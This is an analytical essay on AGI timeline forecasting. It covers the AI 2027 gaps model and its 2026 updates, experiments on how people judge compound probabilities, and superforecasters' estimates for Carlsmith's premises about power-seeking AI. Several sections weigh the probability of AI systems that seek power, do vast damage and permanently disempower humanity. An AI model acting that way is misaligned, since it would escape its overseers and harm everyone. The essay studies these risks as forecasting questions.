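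Growth rates compound over the years, much as the probabilities in a list of milestones compound when multiplied. Ten years of growth at 200% a year gives a result more than 4,000 times larger than ten years at 30%. Alexander also found that the model's smaller errors all made its forecast dates later, so they could not cancel out. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those he considered typical in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had blamed this kind of overconfidence on treating important growth rates as single fixed values.

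### The AI 2027 gaps model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Such an AI can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

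Lifland's preferred method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people typically spend up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, listed what such an AI would still lack, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same gaps.

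| Gap | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Managing several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialising in the work of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
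| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws a length for each gap from a wide distribution and adds up the lengths. It then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was January 2032.

The draws are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7, so a run with one short gap tends to have others. Lifland gave each gap a 10% chance of being very short, for instance under 0.8 months for working without feedback. All seven would be that short in only one run in ten million if the gaps were independent, but in one run in ten if they were perfectly correlated. In those runs, all seven gaps together would take about six months.

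An extra gap still makes success within a fixed window less likely, but how much less depends on the length of the window. Suppose the total time needed to close the gaps already on a list follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 36 months and an 80% chance of falling between 12 and 108 months. The forecaster then adds a gap that takes exactly 6 months to close.

| Window | Chance before | Chance after | Equivalent milestone probability |
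|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 3 years | 50% | 42% | 83% |
| 10 years | 92% | 91% | 99% |

The median moves by six months, and the arithmetic gives the conditional probabilities in the last column. In a conjunctive estimate, the forecaster would have to judge each of these probabilities directly and remember to revise it when the deadline changed.

A forecast that adds up months can still be wrong if its estimates of those months are bad. Schwarz explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* why FutureSearch expected longer gaps, especially for work without feedback. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, developers will probably need about as long to produce training data for it or check an AI's attempts. Both forecasts used the same list of gaps, but the two sets of medians differ by 32 months.

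The fullest criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which implied that AI would reach the required score between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal also objected that the gap estimates are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody can validate them.

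The most telling objection concerned the length of task that AI can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found to be growing exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% probability to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The task length becomes infinite within four years, even if it starts at a nanosecond. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite task length and the other reached only a few months.

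This objection does the most damage to a simpler version of the forecast that relies on task length alone. In the gaps version, it mainly affects the first row of the table. Lifland revised both versions in May 2025, partly to allow for diminishing returns to research, and his median for the gaps version moved to March 2030. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged that some of the criticisms had been useful in building the group's next model.

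A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* doubted the whole approach, because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires and keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The "anything else" row allows for this, but its size is also a guess, and if it is too small, the forecast date will be too early.

### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

In December 2025 the group replaced the list of gaps with a simulation of AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines computing power, human labour and AI labour to calculate how fast AI improves, and better AI then contributes more labour. The first of its three stages ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself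 until it is superintelligent or reaches limits.

The forecasters extrapolated METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. This was a weak point, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace a coding staff, or whether each doubling of task length gets easier. Their model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. Its author complained that the larger model's parameter for whether doublings get easier could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

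The forecasts also depended on the choice of threshold. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo reduced the task length he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. He and Lifland also concluded that task lengths were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

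By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their simplest version subtracts one from the speed-up, so that zero means no benefit, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

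Raising the threshold from a speed-up of 20 to 32 delays the result by only three and a half months. The result depends more on the assumed current speed-up. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 to be roughly the lowest plausible value, and using it would delay the result by almost two years, to April 2030.

A larger change came in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large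 by November.

All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They defined this arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

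The forecasters' simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran the full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by the amount observed in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Adding an estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast somewhat later, because it implied slower growth since then.

Filtering the runs against one observation revises every stage at once, because a run with fast progress so far usually has parameters that also make the later stages fast. Users of a long list have to make these revisions by hand. But the surviving runs have parameters that the model's builders had thought very unlikely, and the builders had not worked out why the model was wrong. If the error comes from something outside the model, the runs that match November's figure may match it for the wrong reasons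 and be of little use for predicting 2027.

The observation itself is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

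The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report. Cotra's view was closer to the forecasters'. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

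### What the models leave out

The November forecast is a conditional probability, and turning it into an unconditional one requires an estimate of whether people will slow AI down. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The unconditional probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

With these invented numbers, an event that was more likely than not becomes slightly less likely than not. The forecast may also affect whether its own condition holds. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a slower pace because they expected such rapid progress, and the more people they persuade, the less likely development is to continue at full speed.

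Lifland and Jurkovic had likewise assumed no deliberate slowdown, no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no serious disruption of supply chains. These are mostly the events that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders covered with their derailment factors. Leaving them out matters much less over a short window. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war within twenty years at 40%, which is about 2.5% a year if the risk is constant. That hardly affects a forecast for the following year, but over the thirty years to Cotra's original median it compounds to more than 50%.

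In a short-term forecast, omitting unmeasured skills probably matters more than omitting war. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* notes that METR's tasks come from software engineering and related fields, along with tests of reasoning. Even within software, the type of task matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy to check, AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle in METR's set. Its author had expected a factor of four. A trend in checkable work may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will manage work whose quality takes months to judge.

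The forecasters know their models omit things and have usually moved their final answers later to compensate. In April 2025 Lifland moved his median for a superhuman coder from 2028 to 2030, and Jurkovic moved his from 2027 to 2028. Schwarz reported that FutureSearch moved its date from January 2032 to November 2033. In December 2025 Lifland added about a year and a half to the AI Futures Model's result for an automated coder, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range in both directions.

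These adjustments support the view that leaving out obstacles makes the raw dates too early. But errors in what the models do include have been at least as large, making some forecasts too early and others too late. Cotra's model omitted wars and still gave dates that were much too late, because algorithms improved so quickly. The *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised that estimate to 75%. The scenario's more cautious successor underestimated how much AI would speed up research.

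Critics allege that long lists of milestones bias estimates downward, because a forecaster can enter any doubt as another milestone. Adding up months has the opposite bias. A doubt such as regulation, which may cause no delay or stop the work for decades, has no obvious place in the sum, so the forecaster is tempted to assume it away. The gaps model also gives every gap a finite length, so it cannot represent an obstacle that researchers never overcome. Unless outside events interrupt the work, the model makes eventual success certain.

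Much of the gap between these forecasts and the 0.4% estimate exists because they predict different things. A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need a robot body, can cost more than $25 an hour, and can work in a single company's data centres. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that people would build the robots, chip factories and power plants for transformative AGI by 2043, and they expected the necessary breakthroughs to come late in that window. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that leaves about fifteen years for construction, with far more research labour to help. A forecaster who expects such a researcher in 2027 but still doubts transformative AGI by 2043 has to explain which of the remaining steps would take that long.

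## Experiments on how people judge compound events

The dispute between Yudkowsky and the defenders of long lists is partly about psychology. Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply many stages estimate probabilities that are too low, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think people who don't list the stages overlook requirements and estimate probabilities that are too high. Psychologists have studied both errors since the 1970s, mostly with gambles and quiz questions, because they can check the answers.

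### Runs of likely events

Maya Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and one on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three of her bets. Each involves drawing marbles from a bag and putting each marble back before the next draw.

| Bet | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
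|---|---|---|
| Draw red once | 50% | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row | 90% | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries | 10% | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |

A significant majority preferred the run of seven to the single draw. People also preferred the single draw to the bet on at least one red in seven. Both times, most of them chose the bet they were less likely to win. The chances of winning differed by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the bias but not its size.

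Tversky and Kahneman attribute the choices to anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. Someone thinking about the run of seven starts from 90% and doesn't come down far enough. In one demonstration, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

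They thought the bias mattered most in planning. Developing a new product requires a series of successes, so people who anchor on the high chance of each one will be too hopeful about the product. People also underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor will malfunction, because they anchor on the low chance of each part failing even though there are many parts and any one of them can cause a malfunction.

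In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985), participants saw sets of three spinners, each partly black, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The true chance was 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%, depending on the set. The chance for all three cannot be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, but only 22% of participants kept their estimates within this limit for all twelve sets.

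The true probabilities averaged 4.8%. People who broke the rule at most twice gave estimates averaging 6.8%, and those who broke it at least ten times gave estimates averaging 34%. Even the more careful group overestimated the 0.2% events by a factor of at least five.

Both groups judged single spinners fairly accurately, so most of the error came from combining the probabilities. Of the 36 participants who received the three probabilities as numbers instead of pictures, 16 still broke the rule at least ten times. A calculator would have corrected nearly all of these errors. It would do the same for a forecaster who already had good conditional probabilities for the AGI milestones, but those are much harder to judge than how much of a spinner is black.

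### Detailed stories

People can also judge an event more likely when it includes an extra condition. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination, and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second description can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

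A test with professional forecasters is closer to AGI forecasting. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. Everyone chose from nine answers ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

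The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension. People naturally ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and their high answer raises their estimate for both events together.

Since each forecaster saw only one version, nobody contradicted themselves, and it isn't clear which group was further from the truth. The story may have misled the people who read it, or those who saw the shorter question may not have thought of an invasion, which would make their 0.14% estimate too low. A month-by-month scenario about AGI can likewise mislead readers or remind them of a possibility they had overlooked. A list of milestones offers some protection against a persuasive story, because the forecaster has to give each added event a probability,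 and none can raise the combined probability.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the answers about Linda to resemblance, because she seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) disputes this. It points out that the share of people who commit the fallacy varies from about 10% to 85%, depending on the events. It also cites a 1991 experiment that joined statements about two different people, such as Linda being a feminist and a man called Bill playing jazz. No single person could resemble that combination, but the fallacy was just as common.

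Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by recalling episodes and counting how many include the event, but sometimes misread an episode. If they misread a fraction d of them, the average estimate of an event with true probability P is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

Estimates therefore drift towards 50%. They also vary at random, so people will sometimes rate a combined event as more likely than one of its parts, especially when the two have similar true probabilities.

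This theory explains the marble bets less well than anchoring does. People who misread the odds would still, on average, judge a 50% chance to be 50% and a 48% chance to be slightly less, so at most half of the participants should have preferred the run of seven.

### Dividing an event into pieces

The way a question is divided changes people's answers, so if people overrate a whole plan, dividing it into parts may not correct the error.

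In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Its main branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, with a last branch for all other problems. Participants, including experienced mechanics, estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

Some participants saw a diagram with several branches missing. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they adjusted little for the omissions. When the researchers presented one branch as two, people gave its causes more weight in total. Adding detail to the diagram had only small effects, which suggests that asking for separate estimates matters more than describing a cause at length.

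*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less affected by missing branches, though they still didn't adjust fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons for the error: the missing causes may not come to mind, the label "all other" may be ambiguous, or people may trust that the tree is complete. Readers of a list of AGI milestones could make the same mistake about missing requirements or routes.

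Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such effects. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

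People usually judge an event more probable when its description lists the separate ways it could happen. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though both phrases describe the same event.

To rule out the possibility that people take the mention of cancer as a hint that it is common, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to take their own telephone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians also showed the effect when judging a hypothetical emergency patient.

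Listing ways to fail can lower a forecast of success for the same reason. Suppose success has a support of 40 and "failure" a support of 60, so a forecaster gives success a 40% chance. The forecaster then considers failure caused by war, regulation, a chip shortage or a technical obstacle, and the combined support for failure rises to 100. The estimated chance of success falls to 40/140, or 29%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes the reverse process, in which grouping alternatives together reduces the support people see for them.

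Missing any one milestone on the list is enough to prevent AGI by the deadline. The five derailment factors in the 2023 paper imply a 62% chance of a delay that makes a world otherwise on schedule miss the deadline. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had made a single estimate for all such delays, they might have said 40%, which would have raised their overall probability from 0.40% to 0.64%.

A forecaster may overlook real dangers when answering the single question and exaggerate them when answering the five separate ones. Support theory predicts that the answers will differ, but choosing between 62% and 40% requires outside evidence, such as how often wars have delayed technologies.

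### Whether estimating the parts improves accuracy

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, tested decomposition directly. Participants estimated quantities found in an almanac and gave a range of values for each to express their uncertainty. In one condition, they estimated the quantity itself. In another, they estimated components chosen by the experimenters, who also supplied the formula for combining them. In a third, participants chose both the components and the formula.

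Decomposition made no significant difference to the accuracy of the middle estimates or to how well the ranges reflected participants' real uncertainty, but direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. When participants estimated directly, the true value was often above a level they had given it only a 1% chance of exceeding. When they decomposed the problem, the true value was often below a level they had given it a 99% chance of exceeding.

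This is a reason not to treat decomposition as a neutral correction, but it doesn't show whether an AGI estimate will be too high or too low. An almanac quantity, unlike a probability, has no upper limit of 100%.

*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* reports a more encouraging result. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. For a statement A and a related event B, the combined estimate is the average of the chance of A if B is true and the chance of A if B is false, weighted by the chance of each case.

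The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when students answered the questionnaire again. The proposed explanation is that combining several answers reduces random error.

That benefit depends on how the component estimates are combined. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for the random error of a combined estimate from the characteristics of its components. For example, suppose B has a 50% chance, and A has a 70% chance if B happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If each of these three answers typically varies by 10 percentage points, independently of the others, the combined estimate of 55% for A varies by only about 8. This is because the calculation averages the two conditional answers, so their errors partly cancel.

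Independent errors partly cancel when probabilities are multiplied, but the product's proportional error still grows with the number of factors. If each of ten probabilities typically varies by a tenth of its own value, their product varies by about a third. A direct estimate of the whole could vary by a fifth, twice as much as each part, and still be more reliable than the product.

The business students' method also includes the case where B doesn't happen, which a conjunctive estimate leaves out. The experiment therefore supports using conditional probabilities, but it does not support leaving out alternative routes.

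The Effective Altruism Forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of multiplying probabilities to forecast a yes-or-no event, and found little evidence for or against the method. A 2006 research review quoted in the post describes several successes with decomposition, but they concern predicting series of numbers. In one, forecasters did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. According to the review, decomposition can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making so many judgements tires people out.

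The warning about unfamiliar parts applies strongly to AGI. Whether AGI will exist by 2043 is a hard question, but it is about the world people live in. To judge whether running an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour, given that people have invented the algorithms and a way for it to learn faster than humans, forecasters must first imagine a world they have never seen.

The post proposed a small experiment in which about four people would split 70 forecasts, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to decompose the question. They would finish in less than six hours. A sample this small could still expose a very large bias. If the forecasters multiplied probabilities and gave each of 70 independent events a 0.4% chance, but the true chance was 10%, about seven would happen when they had expected at most one. Detecting smaller errors would require more questions. The questions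 would also have to be about the near future to give results soon, so the experiment wouldn't test twenty-year forecasts.

### Which method errs more

Costello and Watts's formula can show how one weakness in judgement affects both methods. With an error rate of 5%, each estimate moves on average a tenth of the way towards 50%, as in the earlier example of splitting an event into parts. The next table applies this shift to ten milestones, judged either as one event or as separate conditional probabilities that are then multiplied.

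| True probability of each milestone | True total | Whole judged at once | Product of the judged parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| 90% | 35% | 36% | 22% |
| 80% | 11% | 15% | 7% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.01% |

Judging a compound event as a whole works well when the event is fairly likely and badly when it is very unlikely, while the reverse is true of multiplying the probabilities of its parts. A forecaster would therefore need a rough idea of how likely AGI is to know which method to trust, which is the point in dispute. Averaging the two estimates would not reliably solve the problem, since both are too low in the top row.

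If the true chance of transformative AGI by 2043 were 0.4%, the formula would give the lowest contest judge's answer, 10%, at an error rate of about 10%. It would give the highest answer, about 45%, only at an error rate of 45%, which is close to random guessing. Drift towards 50% is therefore a plausible explanation for an answer near the bottom of the judges' range but a poor one for an answer near the top. Even this comparison stretches the theory, which describes people counting remembered episodes, since nobody has episodes of AGI to remember.

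The car experiments have a similar limit. Mechanics have seen many cars that wouldn't start, and they can learn from repair records which causes are common. AGI forecasters have no such records. The mechanics' errors are therefore a reason to expect errors with AGI lists too, but a poor guide to how large those errors will be.

The bets and spinners differ from AGI milestones mainly in being independent. One spinner has no effect on another, so it is a mistake to judge the chance of three succeeding together as close to that of the least likely one. AGI milestones often share causes, and then the same habit can give a better answer than multiplying unconditional probabilities. In the earlier example of easy and hard worlds, ten milestones each had a 60% chance, and the true chance of all ten was 17.4%. A guess of 20% would be nearly right in that example, but more than thirty times too high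 if the milestones were independent.

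## When forecasters give both the parts and the whole

AI forecasters have sometimes given probabilities for both the parts of a forecast and the whole, which allows a closer test than experiments with marbles or spinners. The most useful case concerns Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Only the first of its six premises is about timelines, but its reviewers faced the same difficulties as anyone who multiplies the probabilities of AGI milestones.

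Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, arranged to pay Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report and forecast AGI. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered on their own. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the larger group made its final forecasts in May 2023.

The systems in Carlsmith's first premise outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

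| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
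| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the figures above** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Stated total** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The breakdown shows that the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the last three premises. Their final medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but doubted that such systems would do enormous damage or take control.

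Carlsmith regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, and the superforecasters were split on it. In September, nine gave it at least 95% and eight gave it 20% or less. In a group this divided, a few people joining or changing their minds can move the median a long way, which may partly explain why the median fell from 76.5% to 40%.

### Why medians do not multiply

In May the superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their median estimates for the parts. This looks like the bias Yudkowsky described, but some of the gap may be an artifact of the arithmetic.

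Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives them 90% and 30%, another gives 30% and 90%, and the third gives 30% to both. The median for each premise is 30%, and the product of the two medians is 9%. But two of the forecasters have individual products of 27%, so that is the median of the three products. Multiplying the medians therefore gives an answer three times too low, even though each forecaster multiplied correctly.

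The error can also go the other way. If the three pairs are 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the medians multiply to 25%, while the median of the three products is 9%.

The superforecasters' individual answers from September are public, and 20 of the 21 gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's six numbers and taking the median of the products gives 0.14%, about a sixth of the 0.9% from multiplying the median answers for each premise. Most forecasters gave at least one premise a very low probability, which made their product small, but they did not all doubt the same premise. The mean of the twenty products is higher, at 1.5%, because three people had products of about 3%, 8% and 16%.

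The product of the medians was higher than the median stated total in September and lower in May. From September to May, the product fell by about three-quarters while the median stated total more than tripled. The public spreadsheet has no individual answers from May, so it doesn't show how much of that month's gap comes from multiplying medians.

### How often the two answers differ

Good Judgment raised the multiple-stage fallacy in its survey, asking the superforecasters whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total in one step, and if so, in which direction. Comparing their September totals with their estimates for the premises gives some indication of the answer.

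Seventeen of the forecasters gave six usable probabilities and an overall estimate. For thirteen of them, the overall estimate matches the product of the six, allowing for rounding. One of these estimates is 0.000002%, which hardly anyone would reach by intuition. Most of the thirteen probably just multiplied their six probabilities, so their overall estimates are not independent judgements, and the agreement is not evidence that the method is unbiased.

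The other four gave these answers:

| Superforecaster | Product of the six premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The two largest gaps may come from a misunderstanding. AI expert 4 gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and AI expert 9 gave them 40%, 15% and 10%. These look like unconditional probabilities, and multiplying those would repeat the double counting in the example of the town's graduates. If they are, even experienced forecasters can miss an instruction to condition that appears in every question.

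Carlsmith's report also had an earlier set of reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers. Nine of them gave a single number for each premise and for the total, and all but Kokotajlo gave totals that match the product of their premises. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he put the chance of catastrophe at 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. His total may also include catastrophes that the six premises do not cover, since reviewers could give totals that did not come from the premises.

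Across the two groups, five of 26 totals differ from the product, and four of those five are higher. Yudkowsky's argument predicts that direction, but five people is a very small sample, and misreadings or additional routes could explain most of the difference. A better experiment would ask a randomly chosen half of the forecasters for the total before showing them any premises.

### Catastrophes outside the premises

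Lifland, another of the early reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 30%, and separately put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at 35% to 40%. The extra 5 to 10 points are his estimate of the risk the premises leave out. Carlsmith made a smaller allowance. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quoted him as saying he would add perhaps a point or two to his 5%. The commenter thought even the higher figure was far too low, because catastrophe seemed to them the natural result unless something surprising prevented it.

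Lifland also thought the wording of the premises led people to imagine a particular AI system and ask whether it would take over, whereas safety requires that no one ever deploys a system that takes over. If twenty developers each had an independent 3% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one did so would be 46%. Someone who pictured a single developer would say 3%, and their final estimate would be too low even if every later conditional probability were correct. Carlsmith replied that his report could perhaps have emphasized this requirement more, but he thought estimating the chance of a good future overall would bring in too many unrelated questions.

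Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters a broader question: if AGI exists by 2070, how likely is it that loss of control over AGI will lead to human extinction, or drastically reduce humanity's potential, by 2200? Their median was 6%. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so multiplying the two gives a risk of about 2.4% from worlds where AGI arrives by then. This is more than twice their total for Carlsmith's scenario, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require his premises, so both answers can be right.

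Members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weeks and then put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. That is 25 times the superforecasters' total for a similar question about 2070, and the thirty extra years can hardly explain the gap. The group acknowledges that its membership leans towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Comparing one group's product of probabilities with another group's direct estimate would therefore mostly measure differences between the groups.

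### A timeline forecast assembled from parts

For AGI timelines, the closest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) used the superforecasters' median answers to several questions as inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. This gave about a 35% chance that developers could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%.

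Here the estimate built from parts was about nine times the direct one, whereas critics of conjunctive estimates expect it to be lower. The difference in structure is a likely reason, because Cotra's model treats enough computation as roughly equivalent to transformative AI and has no input for concerns such as regulation or missing breakthroughs.

The comparison is very rough, though. Hadshar kept Cotra's assumptions about how much computation transformative AI needs, which the superforecasters might have rejected. The survey also defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. People could have the computation, and even the AI, without growth that fast.

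The superforecasters' direct answers were not consistent either. Their median probability of growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Taking medians can't explain the inconsistency this time. Each question had 78 answers, and the median for 2100 could be lower only if some people gave 2100 a lower probability than 2070.

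There was a similar mismatch for AGI. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that it would arise within fifty years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, two years before the end of that period. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and respondents may have answered quickly. Even so, a direct judgement that changes this much with the form of the question is an unreliable standard for checking a product of probabilities.

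### Which kind of AI the question describes

A gap between two estimates can indicate a fault in either method only if both estimates describe the same event. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070, and a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. The first premise requires systems to excel at certain tasks, such as military strategy, but not at everything, and they need only be possible and affordable to build, not already built. Carlsmith noted that these differences in definition make the two answers compatible, but wondered whether they justified so large a gap. If AGI would itself meet the first premise, the two figures imply a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2070, given that the systems in that premise are feasible by then.

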